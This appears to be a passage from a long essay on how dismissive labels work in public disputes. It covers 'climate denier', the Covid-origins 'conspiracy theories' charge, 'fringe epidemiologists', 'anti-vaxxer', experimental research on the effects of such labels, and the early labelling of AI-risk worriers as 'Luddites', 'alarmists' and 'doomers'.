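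Britain is a rough comparison for the United States. The term *climate denier* first appeared in a British magazine, and British politicians and journalists used it and rival labels freely. Yet Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008, and the leaders of the three main parties signed a joint climate pledge in February 2015. The labels were evidently not enough to split British parties as American parties had split. But Britain also had a smaller fossil fuel lobby and a Conservative leader who had campaigned on the environment, so the comparison can't show whether the same words did more damage in the United States. The American argument has continued, and *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* reported in 2026 that contrarian arguments had become more common in Congress.

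## Labels in the Covid disputes, 2020 to 2026

Scientists, officials and journalists were labelling people's views on Covid before much of the evidence came in. Evidence about Covid arrived within months, whereas the evidence that people are warming the planet built up over decades, slowly enough for historians to argue about when doubt stopped being reasonable. Some of the labelled views on Covid were plainly false at the time, but others concerned questions that nobody could yet answer, and a few of these are still open.

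### "Conspiracy theories" about where the virus came from

Twenty-seven scientists published a letter in the Lancet, a leading medical journal, on 19 February 2020 in support of their Chinese colleagues. They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and wrote that researchers who had studied the virus's genome overwhelmingly concluded that it came from wildlife.

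The genome was good evidence against the idea that somebody had built the virus, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a researcher in Wuhan had caught a wild bat virus in a laboratory or while collecting samples. Such a virus could have the same genome as one that reached humans through a market. Van Helden, Butler and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *An appeal for an objective, open, and transparent scientific debate* that almost everyone accepts that the virus descends from a natural one, but that this doesn't explain how it came to infect people. Readers could take the Lancet letter to condemn only those who alleged a plot, or to mean that anyone who suspected a laboratory was a conspiracy theorist, which is how van Helden and colleagues read it.

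Eighteen days before the letter, experts disagreed about the origin of the virus. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, wrote that day in his notes on a conference call with prominent scientists that "there was not total agreement", according to Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026). In later entries he was almost certain that the virus had evolved naturally but kept an open mind about a leak. Scientists should ask such questions about a new virus, so there is nothing sinister in this. But settling the question in eighteen days would have taken remarkable evidence, which the genome studies did not provide.

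Readers of the letter were also not told that its organiser, the zoologist Peter Daszak, had for years funded and worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the suspicions, as Times Higher Education reported in June 2021. The signatories had declared no competing interests, and the Lancet now added a long statement of Daszak's competing interests. Unlike the students whom Dodd and Bradshaw told about the driver's lawyer, the Lancet's readers had no reason to be wary, because the letter appeared to come from people with no stake in the matter.

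Van Helden and colleagues wrote that the letter had a "silencing effect" on scientists and science journalists. Until May 2021, much of the press treated a leak as a fringe conspiracy theory, and Facebook banned the claim as misinformation, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite journals under scrutiny over role in Wuhan lab leak debate* (2021). It is hard to know how much of this was due to the letter, because Donald Trump had promoted the leak theory in spring 2020, which gave many journalists and scientists a separate reason to avoid it.

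The mood changed when 18 scientists wrote in a letter to *Science* that an accident and a natural spillover "both remain viable" (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *Investigate the origins of COVID-19*). They complained that a joint study by China and the World Health Organization (WHO) had called an accident "extremely unlikely" after giving it 4 of 313 pages. Jesse Bloom told Zimmer and Gorman (2021) that anyone who claimed high certainty was going beyond the available evidence. Another of the 18, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, went on to do some of the most important work supporting an animal origin.

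*Science, not speculation, is essential to determine how SARS-CoV-2 reached humans* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, July 2021) was more carefully worded than the first letter. It described the earlier position as a "working view", added that opinions are "neither data nor conclusions", and did not repeat the phrase about conspiracy theories. Twenty-four of the 27 people who signed the first letter also signed this one.

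The evidence for an animal origin is much stronger than it was in 2020. The earliest known cases cluster around the Huanan market in Wuhan, and swabs from its wildlife section contained both the virus and genetic material from susceptible animals such as raccoon dogs, though nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Worobey puts the chance of such a cluster forming by coincidence after a laboratory leak at 1 in 10,000. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) found virologists much less divided than US intelligence agencies, some of which favour a leak with low to moderate confidence.

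In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a 27-member WHO expert group reported that the weight of the evidence suggests spillover from animals. China had still not handed over the early genetic sequences, market records and laboratory information that WHO had requested (WHO, 2025). *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2* (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025) describes the group's findings on the other three hypotheses. The group ruled out imported frozen food, found deliberate manipulation largely unsupported, and could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident. In February 2026, 23 of the members restated this position in Nature (excerpted in *COVID's origins*, University of Nebraska Medical Center).

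Meanwhile the US government treats the lab leak as settled. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", although the WHO group could not establish where the virus came from. In July 2026 the White House accused Fauci of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). Some of the intelligence records are still secret, and Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the government could release more of them.

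A fair test of a label is whether anyone had established the fact it presupposes by the time the speaker used it. Later discoveries don't change the answer. If somebody proves next year that the virus came from a raccoon dog, the 27 scientists will have been right about its origin, but they will still have treated an open question as closed. Likewise, proof of an accident would not vindicate people who announced in January 2020 that China had released a weapon.

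The test also depends on which claim the speaker means. Komesaroff and Dwyer (2023), in *The Question of the Origins of COVID-19 and the Ends of Science*, say that genome analysis has clearly refuted deliberate engineering, but only that detailed investigations have found no evidence of a leak. The virologist Edward Holmes and three colleagues, who argued for a natural origin in an influential 2020 paper, make a similar distinction in the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025). They write that a laboratory origin is "not, in itself, a conspiracy theory", and reserve the term for claims such as the allegation that officials rewarded them with grants for dismissing that possibility. They have an obvious interest in the matter, but they use the term better than the Lancet letter did, because they apply it to an alleged conspiracy.

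### "Fringe epidemiologists"

In early October 2020, before any large trial had shown that a Covid vaccine worked, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration. The three professors wanted governments to protect the old and the sick while everyone else lived normally and built up immunity through infection.

On 8 October 2020 Francis Collins, the head of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Fauci about "the three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down" of the declaration's premises. Asking for a rebuttal was reasonable, but by using a definite description, like *the hype about AI*, Collins took the professors' marginal status for granted. The email became public in December 2021, but Collins had already used "fringe" publicly in October 2020, when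 he told the Washington Post that the proposal was "a fringe component of epidemiology".

*Fringe* can mean that people have little standing in their profession or that few of their colleagues share their view. About a week after the declaration, its opponents published the John Snow Memorandum in the Lancet under a title that began "Scientific consensus". The epidemiologist John Ioannidis later reported in BMJ Open that 21 of the declaration's 47 key signatories and 15 of the memorandum's 34 were among the most cited scientists in their fields, or about 44% of each group. The groups differed more on Twitter, where 13 of the memorandum's key signatories had more than 50,000 followers by November 2021, compared with 4 of the declaration's. Ioannidis suggested that this made the memorandum's view look more dominant than it was.

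Ioannidis had criticised lockdowns himself and had worked with Bhattacharya, but anyone can check his citation counts. They are good evidence that the declaration's leading supporters were not cranks. They don't show how many epidemiologists agreed with it, because the signatories came from 30 different fields and had chosen to sign. The longer lists of signatures don't show this either, because anyone could add a name on the declaration's website, and Sky News found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" there. The head of WHO and many public health organisations rejected the plan, so its supporters were probably a minority, but nobody had measured how small.

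The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 correctly stated that the risk of death from Covid rose enormously with age. Nobody knew then how long immunity would last, whether governments could shield the old while the virus spread among the young, or when a vaccine would arrive. Two later developments count heavily against the declaration's plan. The first good vaccine trial result came about five weeks after the declaration, so people who avoided infection that winter could soon get protection from a vaccine without the danger of infection. Reinfections then became common as the virus changed.

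Its critics also got some things wrong. Long school closures set many children back, and in 2023 Collins said that public health officials had attached infinite value to saving a life and none to the disruption they caused. Researchers still disagree about how many lives each restriction saved, so neither side should call that question settled. The Nation (2025) criticises the political scientists Macedo and Lee for suggesting there is no proof that anything except vaccination saved lives, and points to the large body of research that tries to measure the effects.

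The John Snow Memorandum called the declaration's approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". This is stronger language than *fringe*, but opponents can answer it with evidence that the approach would work, whereas an epidemiologist called fringe can only point to his credentials. The word did not end Bhattacharya's influence. In 2025 he became head of the NIH, the job Collins had held.

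### Refusers, the hesitant and "anti-vaxxers"

People who still campaign against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine on the ground that it causes autism are rejecting an established finding, and the label *anti-vaxxer* fits them exactly. The claim comes from a 1998 paper that the Lancet retracted in 2010, and later studies have tested it thoroughly. One followed 657,461 Danish children and found no more autism among those who had received the vaccine than among those who had not.

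But "anti-vaxxer" covers many other people. Merriam-Webster's definition includes anyone who opposes vaccine mandates, so a doctor who has had every recommended dose but opposes mandates could qualify. People also use the word for those who are merely putting off a decision.

Anyone who called people anti-vaxxers for wanting to wait before getting a Covid vaccine would have been wrong about most of them within six months. In December 2020 KFF, an American health research organisation, asked people about the new vaccines. It found that 34% wanted one as soon as possible, 39% wanted to wait and see how it worked for others, 9% would get it only if required, and 15% definitely did not want it. In June 2021 KFF went back to people it had first interviewed in January. By then 54% of those who had planned to wait had received at least one dose, as had 24% of those who had said "definitely not"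 or "only if required".

Waiting was also easier to defend in December 2020 than later. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, which had about 43,000 participants, 162 people in the placebo group caught Covid, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group. This was very strong evidence that the vaccine prevented illness in the short run, but a trial of that size can't detect very rare side effects. In 2021 regulators identified some, including heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, mostly in young men. For most adults these risks were far smaller than those of the disease. By mid-2021 the evidence that the vaccines prevented severe illness and death was overwhelming, and denying it was harder to defend than hesitating had been in December.

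Other questions about the same vaccines stayed open. In September 2021 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 16 to 2 against approving boosters for everyone aged 16 and over. Two senior FDA vaccine officials had just argued in the Lancet that the general population did not yet need them. It would be absurd to call these people anti-vaxxers, but a parent who made the same argument online may well have been called one.

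Health bodies mostly avoid it. WHO's advisers defined *vaccine hesitancy* in 2014 as "delay in acceptance or refusal of vaccines despite availability of vaccination services". That term is politer, but it covers both people who refuse and people who are waiting, and it makes firm refusal sound like indecision, much as *doubter* did in the Associated Press's advice on climate. WHO's 2022 wording, "conflicted about, or opposed to" vaccination, at least names both states of mind. WHO's European office makes a sharper distinction in its guidance for public debates, reserving *vocal vaccine denier* for people who reject vaccines and won't change their minds whatever the evidence. It tells health workers to address the audience rather than the denier. Its list of deniers' techniques closely follows the five marks that Diethelm and McKee took from the Hoofnagles.

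The term *denialism* has since been applied to governments as well as campaigners. In October 2026 The Skeptic published "Denialism as health policy", an essay by Seth Kalichman, the psychologist who had applied the term to the AIDS dissidents. Whether the phrase fits depends on the policy. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. No study could rule it out completely, so this is an impossible demand of the kind the Hoofnagles described, and it casts doubt on a finding that was settled long before. A decision to stop offering Covid boosters to healthy children is different, because Britain doesn't offer them either and its health authorities accept vaccine science.

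### The cost of waiting for certainty

Many scientists worry that such careful distinctions help people who spread false claims. *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 statement by virologists, asks scientists and public figures to limit speculation that can become "fodder for misinformation and conspiracy theories". Holmes and his colleagues think that journalists who gave the leak theory equal weight encouraged the conspiracy theories, which politicians then used to justify cutting research. Van Helden and colleagues feared instead that closing the debate would encourage conspiracy theories. Both views are plausible, but neither group measured the effect it described.

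The worry is most serious when delay is dangerous. A person deciding about a vaccine during an outbreak can't wait ten years for more data, and Mbeki's panel on AIDS had shown how much harm an official show of open-mindedness can do. The test also can't require certainty before anyone uses a label. Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale (2021), in *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy*, favoured an animal origin but wrote that on this question science can provide "only probabilities, not certainty". If *established* meant certain, nothing would qualify, and the test would become another impossible demand. The word has to describe roughly the position the case for HIV as the cause of AIDS had reached by 2000, when several independent kinds of evidence agreed and no serious rival explanation was left.

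People can act on a probability, and say how high they think it is, without pretending the matter is settled. With a few more lines in their letter of February 2020, the 27 scientists could have condemned the rumour that the virus was a Chinese weapon, said that they thought a wildlife origin much more likely than an accident, and asked China to open its records.

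## What experiments show about the effects of labels

The scientists who argued over *denier* in PNAS and over "conspiracy theories" in the Lancet predicted how these words would affect people but didn't measure the effects. Psychologists and political scientists have measured some such effects, mostly on bystanders, who read or hear a label without being its target. They have studied the targets less, and experiments on experts are even harder to find. A label could easily affect these groups differently.

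### Calling an idea a conspiracy theory

In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), the psychologist Michael Wood tested whether calling an idea a conspiracy theory makes people less likely to believe it. In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated the likelihood of 20 claims on a 5-point scale. Some were asked about each "idea" and others about each "conspiracy theory". Fifteen of the claims were speculative, such as that the government commits terrorism on its own soil, and they averaged 2.46 with either wording. The other five described things that had really happened, such as mind-control experiments by the US government. These averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas. The difference was in the opposite direction from what Wood expected, and it was small enough to be due to chance.

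People may already have had opinions about such claims, so Wood made up a scandal for the second experiment. He showed 802 Americans a news article in which Canada's governing Conservatives denied misusing public money to win an election. The headline contained either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations". Readers rated how likely, plausible and convincing the accusations were, among other things, on a 7-point scale. The ratings averaged 4.81 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second. That is a Cohen's *d* of 0.07, meaning the difference between the averages was 0.07 times the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. Allowing for chance, the label could have lowered the average by as much as 0.23 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a slight one.

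Wood's study is too narrow to show that the phrase has no effect, though other researchers often cite it for that claim. His readers had no stake in Canadian politics, and he asked what they thought of the accusations, not whether they would repeat them at work. Such ratings would not detect the silencing that van Helden and colleagues blamed on the Lancet letter, because a scientist can think a laboratory accident quite likely and still decide not to mention it.

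People may also call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it implausible. Karen Douglas of the University of Kent and her team proposed this explanation and ran four studies on it, according to PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory* (2022). If they are right, people's disbelief in the ideas they call conspiracy theories is not evidence that the label persuaded anyone.

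At least one dismissive label seems to benefit the people who use it. De Kleer (2024), in *Cry "Fake News" and Gain Support*, describes research by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno in which politicians gained support by dismissing real news stories as misinformation. But unlike *doomer*, the label "fake news" gives anyone who believes it a reason to ignore the story, because it means the story is false.

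### Insults under an article

The best-known experiment on name-calling in disputes about technology is *The “Nasty Effect”* (2014), by Anderson, Brossard and colleagues. A representative sample of 2,338 Americans read a balanced article about nanotechnology, followed by readers' comments. According to Scientific American's *Academic tone-trolling*, the comments made the same points in every version, but some were polite and others included name-calling and other rudeness.

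The rude comments drove readers apart in how risky they thought nanotechnology was. Name-calling could raise or lower the perceived risk, depending on readers' earlier attitude to the technology, according to a 2013 news release from UW-Madison, Brossard's university. More and less religious readers also moved apart. This is evidence that bystanders became more entrenched, and it comes from a technology that most people knew little about.

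Later evidence supports the theory less well. In *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), researchers at the University of Zurich repeated the experiment with 162 people and added nuclear power as a topic. They found no effect for nanotechnology, and found one for nuclear power only in combination with people's prior attitudes. But with about 80 people per topic, they could easily have missed a modest effect, so their result weakens the original finding without overturning it.

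In *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, Till (2025) describes a larger trial that compared insults with factual replies and randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to five groups. Four groups watched a YouTube influencer claim that medical science rests mostly on lies. Under the video, one group saw comments attacking the influencer personally, one saw factual replies, one saw a mixture of the two and one saw no comments. The fifth group watched a video unrelated to science.

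The kind of comment made no difference to viewers' trust in scientists, belief in science or belief in conspiracies. The insults didn't polarise these viewers, but they didn't help the scientists' side either. Viewers tended to find the factual comments the most informative and trustworthy. Over half of the participants had a degree, and most already thought highly of science, so the comments had little room to improve their attitudes.

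Till also summarises research on other ways to answer people who reject science. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch found that audiences' beliefs moved towards the evidence when somebody either replied with facts or exposed the speaker's misleading techniques. That supports Diethelm and McKee's advice to expose denialists' tactics, which a person can do without using the word *denialist*. A meta-analysis of corrections found that detailed explanations worked better than just labelling a claim incorrect.

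### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Researchers have compared the effects of "global warming" and "climate change" more often than those of almost any other pair of names, though neither phrase is an insult. *“Global warming” or “climate change”?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reported the original result, from a survey that asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was happening, using one phrase or the other. Among Republicans, 60.2% said "climate change" was happening, but only 44.0% said "global warming" was. Democrats answered almost identically, at 86.4% and 86.9%. Asking about "climate change" instead of "global warming" therefore narrowed the gap between the parties from 42.9 points to 26.2.

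But the two questions differed in more than the name. The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in “climate change” more than “global warming”* (2020) points out that one version said the world's temperature may have been "changing" and the other that it may have been "going up". Someone who thinks the temperature goes up and down could consistently say yes to the first and no to the second.

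Later American experiments found a smaller difference. Lab Manager's *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance* reports a 2017 study, which Schuldt co-wrote, in which 74.4% of Republicans believed in climate change and 65.5% in global warming. Among Democrats, the figure was 94% for both terms. In a 2012 survey of 2,041 Democrats and Republicans, Schwarz (2014) and his co-authors also found that "global warming" lowered Republicans' belief. The phrase also made people in both parties less likely to think that scientists agreed, an effect on Democrats that the question about belief did not show.

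By 2020 the effect on belief seemed to have disappeared. In *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, Soutter and Mõttus (2020) reported a preregistered replication of the original procedure with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They found that 88.8% agreed that climate change was happening and 88.0% that global warming was, and the wording made no difference among conservatives either. *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020), another team's American replication, also found no effect on belief, although people attributed "climate change" to natural causes more often. A 2021 poll tested both wordings on about 30,000 people in 30 European countries. Belief was somewhat higher for "climate change", but people on the left and right reacted in much the same way.

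Nobody knows why the American difference faded. The Psychologist suggests that wording matters less once an issue becomes political, because people keep their side's view whatever the issue is called. That may be part of the reason, but the parties were already far apart in 2009, when Schuldt and colleagues collected their data and found the largest effect. The phrases may have come to mean the same thing to most people. A finding about *doomer* or *denier* could also go out of date within ten years.

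These surveys may also have measured more than belief. Schuldt told Lab Manager that a Republican who denies global warming to a pollster may partly be expressing a dislike of government regulation. If so, some of the original 16 points reflected what people wanted to tell a pollster rather than what they believed about the temperature.

### When the message comes from the other side

As climate politics became more partisan, Republicans heard much of the case for action from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that this caused a backlash. They used computerised text analysis to identify which politicians appeared in climate coverage and what they said, then compared the results with several decades of opinion polls. Climate skepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats.

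Such a comparison can't show which came first, so they also ran an experiment with almost 3,000 Americans. Messages from Democratic leaders made Republicans more skeptical, but the effect was smaller when there was a signal that the two parties agreed. This is better evidence than polls alone that people react against a view because of who holds it. It could also explain the drop in Republican concern between 2001 and 2010 without any effect from the word *denier*.

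A loaded label might still cause the same reaction. If people mostly hear *denier* from Democrats, a Republican who hears it can guess the speaker's party and discount whatever else they say. Something similar seems to have happened when researchers described a package of climate measures to 1,203 people in the rural western United States. Calling it "the Green New Deal" lowered support by 9.1 percentage points. No one has tested whether labels for people also work this way, and AI risk has so far divided people less clearly by party than climate has.

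Party cues may also be weaker outside experiments. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, took 70 real news articles about political proposals and made two versions of each, with and without the references to what party leaders thought. In survey experiments with 12,177 Americans, these references had mostly modest effects on opinions about the proposals. Real articles contain a lot of other information, and their party cues are often vague. The other information in a long article about AI would presumably also weaken the effect of a single use of *doomer*.

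Telling people that a group is disreputable does not reliably make them think so. In a 2024 experiment with 5,526 Spanish adults, researchers showed some of them messages saying that other citizens, the media or politicians found the radical right party Vox unacceptable. None of the messages increased the overall stigma against Vox. The message about other citizens slightly reduced it, mostly because left-wing respondents, who had been more hostile to the party to begin with, rated it as more acceptable after reading the message.

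### Carrot-eaters

Labels may also change what a listener thinks of the person who holds an opinion. *Doomer* and *denialist* are nouns, and calling someone a doomer may make their fear of AI sound like a permanent part of their character. Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman tested a version of this idea in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999). They told 115 children, aged five and seven, about characters such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half of the children heard that Rose "is a carrot-eater" and the other half that she "eats carrots whenever she can". Those who heard the noun thought the habit was more likely to last and to continue in different circumstances.

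Listeners who think Dana's view is as lasting as Rose's taste for carrots have little reason to argue with her. They may also be surprised when she lowers her estimate from 20% to 5% in response to new evidence. But the participants in the experiment were young children, who are still learning which traits are permanent, and most adults know that people change their opinions.

Later work suggests that a noun has less influence when people have other information. *Carrot Eaters or Moving Heads* reports two experiments in which four- and five-year-olds and adults made predictions about imaginary creatures whose category label conflicted with an eye-catching feature. On the whole, their predictions depended more on the feature than on the label. Similarly, a listener who has read Dana's arguments may pay little attention to the noun.

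General statements about a group appear to do more than the label itself to make people see the group as a fixed type. In experiments about an invented people called Zarpies, children and adults who heard sentences like "Zarpies love to eat flowers" came to think that Zarpies are born that way. Those who heard "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers" were no more likely to think so than those who heard the unlabeled "This one loves to eat flowers". Commentators on AI often write both general statements, such as "Doomers don't understand the technology", and statements about individuals, such as "Dana is a doomer". If the finding holds for opinions, the general statements do more to make people think of a fixed type.

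### The people on the receiving end

People rarely welcome these labels. Wood describes an earlier study he did with Douglas of online comments about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Commenters mostly used *conspiracy theory* for views they opposed, and they argued back strongly when somebody applied it to their own. Very few accepted the term, even among those who thought the US government had carried out the attacks. The study shows that the label provokes a reply, but not that it makes anyone more convinced of their view, because Wood and Douglas could not compare these commenters with similar people whom nobody had called conspiracy theorists.

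*Anti-vaxxer* is a partial exception. *Social identity within the anti-vaccine movement* reports that about 22% of Americans call themselves anti-vaxxers and tend to embrace the label as a social identity, based on a survey of more than 1,000 people. Timothy Callaghan of Texas A&M University and his colleagues ran the survey partly because people who see the movement as central to who they are might resist scientific evidence for that reason, according to the university's account. Like the climate skeptics who adopted *denier*, these people aren't necessarily ashamed of the word. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether being called anti-vaxxers helped give them that identity.

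The nearest thing to a proper test is a Swedish study, *When Being in the Minority Feels Threatening* (Renström, Bäck and Remsö, 2026), which recruited 376 people for one experiment and 698 for another. Participants said how close they felt to "the group of vaccine-hesitant individuals", then read an invented social media post. Some read that Swedes were becoming more positive about vaccines or getting vaccinated more. Others read about something unrelated, such as how many people exercise. The study didn't involve insults, but the vaccine posts openly stated part of what people who use the word *denialist* usually take for granted, that the other side has won the argument. The majority in these posts, however, was the general public and not experts.

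On average, the post had no effect on attitudes to vaccines in either experiment. It did make the most strongly vaccine-hesitant people angrier and more upset, and people who felt more upset also had more negative attitudes to vaccines. Renström and colleagues conclude from this that the post strengthened anti-vaccine attitudes among hesitant people through their emotions, though their abstract reads as if they had observed this directly.

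The effect they infer is small. For someone with the highest possible score on vaccine-hesitant identity, their figures imply that the post raised negative emotions by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second. Each extra point of negative emotion went with attitudes that were 0.12 points more negative in the first and 0.23 in the second. Multiplying the two steps gives a shift of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 points on another 7-point scale:

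change in attitude = change in emotion × attitude difference per point of emotion

Even this may be too high, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the post but not who got upset by it. People who already disliked vaccines probably found the post more annoying, and the calculation linking emotions to attitudes didn't adjust for how vaccine-hesitant people were beforehand. So there is fairly good evidence that news of a hostile majority irritates committed dissenters, but only weak evidence that it hardens their views.

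Irritation could make people less willing to engage with a subject even if it doesn't change their opinions, and an experiment that measures only opinions would miss that effect. In an experiment described in The Journalist's Resource, a researcher named Coleman and her team asked 1,200 Americans, about half of them climate skeptics, to read a news article about climate change. Coleman doesn't expect better wording to convert people who reject human-caused warming, but she thinks it could make them willing to read more and talk to others instead of "shutting down".

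Experiments that vary the words *denier*, *science denier*, *anti-vaxxer* or *doomer* and measure the effect on people's views are hard to find, and may not exist. Researchers have instead tested messages about AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and the risks to jobs and children showed the most potential for getting people to act. The test compared topics, not labels, so it doesn't show whether campaigners do better by not sounding like doomers. People could find extinction less moving than their children's future even if the word *doomer* didn't exist.

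Another three experiments, with 10,800 participants, examined the complaint that doomers draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now. They found that narratives about existential risk did not distract participants from immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). This counts against one common reason for using the label dismissively, at least for the public. Lawmakers have less time than survey respondents and might still be distracted.

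### From the public to experts

All of these experiments tested members of the public, but the people who argue over *denialist* and *doomer* have often studied the subject for years. Experts should be harder to mislead about the evidence, as the better-informed readers were in the study by Peters and colleagues. An AI researcher, for example, probably wouldn't change her view of a model's abilities because someone called her a denialist.

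However, experts have more to lose by changing their minds. A member of the public can quietly become less worried about AI, but a professor who has spent five years rejecting the label *doomer* will find it embarrassing to lower her estimate of the risk, because her critics will say they were right about her. If anger or embarrassment hardens views at all, it could harden experts' views more than those of the Swedes, who answered an anonymous questionnaire.

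Some experts move towards the views of people who were rude about them. Michael Worobey, who had wanted a laboratory accident investigated, came to favour an animal origin for Covid despite the talk of conspiracy theories. His case may not be typical, but it shows that a label doesn't always prevent an expert from changing his mind.

The experiments also measured people minutes after a single exposure, whereas experts hear the same labels for years. The effect might build up, or experts might get used to the words, as Americans perhaps did with "global warming". Labels may also influence whose work experts read. An economist who has heard that a group of AI researchers are doomers might never open their papers. Her opinion of the evidence would stay the same, so opinion surveys before and after she heard the label would find no effect, even though it had kept her from reading work she might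 have learned from.

Researchers could test this without much difficulty by pairing AI experts who disagree and having each read the other's written argument. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, would read versions that use *doomers* or *denialists* for the reader's side, and the rest would read versions that describe the reader's position in plain words. The researchers could then count how many points each reader conceded and check a month later whether anyone's estimate of the risk had changed. Forecasting exercises among AI experts have done part of this by having people who disagree exchange reasons, but the organisers didn't vary what the participants called each other.

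## From Luddite and alarmist to doomer in the AI debate, 2014 to 2023

The public debate over whether AI might wipe out humanity grew rapidly in 2014, and the first labels used in it were old ones. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could be very hard to control and might end the species. Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) is a respectful review of the book in an academic journal. Stephen Hawking soon warned that AI could mean the end of the human race, and Elon Musk compared developing it to "summoning the demon".

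The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants faster technological progress, answered with a mock prize, the annual Luddite Award, for whoever had done most to hold back innovation. For the 2015 award, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. Other nominees included Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science, and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels. The alarmists won with 27% of the public vote.

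When ITIF (2016) announced the result of its Luddite Award, its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither of the men receiving it was personally a Luddite. He objected that they had encouraged a "neo-Luddite impulse" in society and might scare away research funding. He may have been right about the funding, but that has no bearing on whether their warning was correct.

The original Luddites didn't hate machines either. Fortune (2023) describes them as skilled users of the textile technology of their day who objected to wealthy industrialists taking away their livelihood. By that account, an illustrator who is angry that a company trained its software on her drawings is much closer to a Luddite than Hawking was.

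Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied to ITIF within days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of powerful technologies. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had raised similar concerns, and argued that if such people are Luddites "then the word has lost its meaning". They also objected to ITIF's statement that it "should not be debatable" that superhuman AI was a long way off. AI researchers were debating it, and their estimates ranged from fairly soon to never.

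Russell and Tegmark also defended their side by writing that it wanted AI research to continue and had no wish to slow it. But in March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and both men signed it. They could no longer answer the charge of being Luddites by saying that nobody wanted to slow anything down. Signing the letter didn't make them Luddites, though, because people who like technology can still want to stop one kind of it.

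The argument that superhuman AI was too far off to worry about came back in 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked distinguished AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Some 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never, and Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider it a threat. In reply, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* observed that the same answers could support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", and that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The reply answers the argument from distance well, but it doesn't show that the dangers of AI and climate change are equally well established. The survey doesn't show that either, because it asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether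 it would hurt anyone.

### Borrowing from the study of denial

People who worried about AI also borrowed from older disputes. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, compared doubts about superintelligence with the tobacco industry's campaign to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Baum distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised skepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation.

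Baum found only hints of the political kind of skepticism in AI. Skeptics weren't paying for advertising campaigns, and Etzioni apologised for a quotation in his article that compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Baum also said that the skeptics might be right and that experts had reached no consensus on superintelligence. He noted that a company might instead talk up the danger to look responsible, much as polluters advertise how green they are. His distinction applies to both sides, which is rare in this literature. But it is hard to use because it depends on what a speaker is trying to achieve, and an AI executive who expresses doubt about the danger may both mean it and want to avoid regulation.

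The label "AI risk denier" is a little older. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, traces it to a paper he wrote in 2015. He also lists several dozen terms critics had applied to people like him or their views, including "fearmongers", "AI weenies", "technophobic", "paranoid" and "luddite".

Yampolskiy adapted the definition in Wikipedia's article on climate change denial to define AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". The definition works for climate change because a scientific consensus exists. As evidence of a consensus on AI, Yampolskiy cites open letters in which thousands of researchers agreed that people should work on making AI safe and beneficial. But a researcher could sign a letter about what to work on while thinking the chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand. He also refers to the consensus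 of "the AI Safety community", but many people join that community because they already think AI is dangerous.

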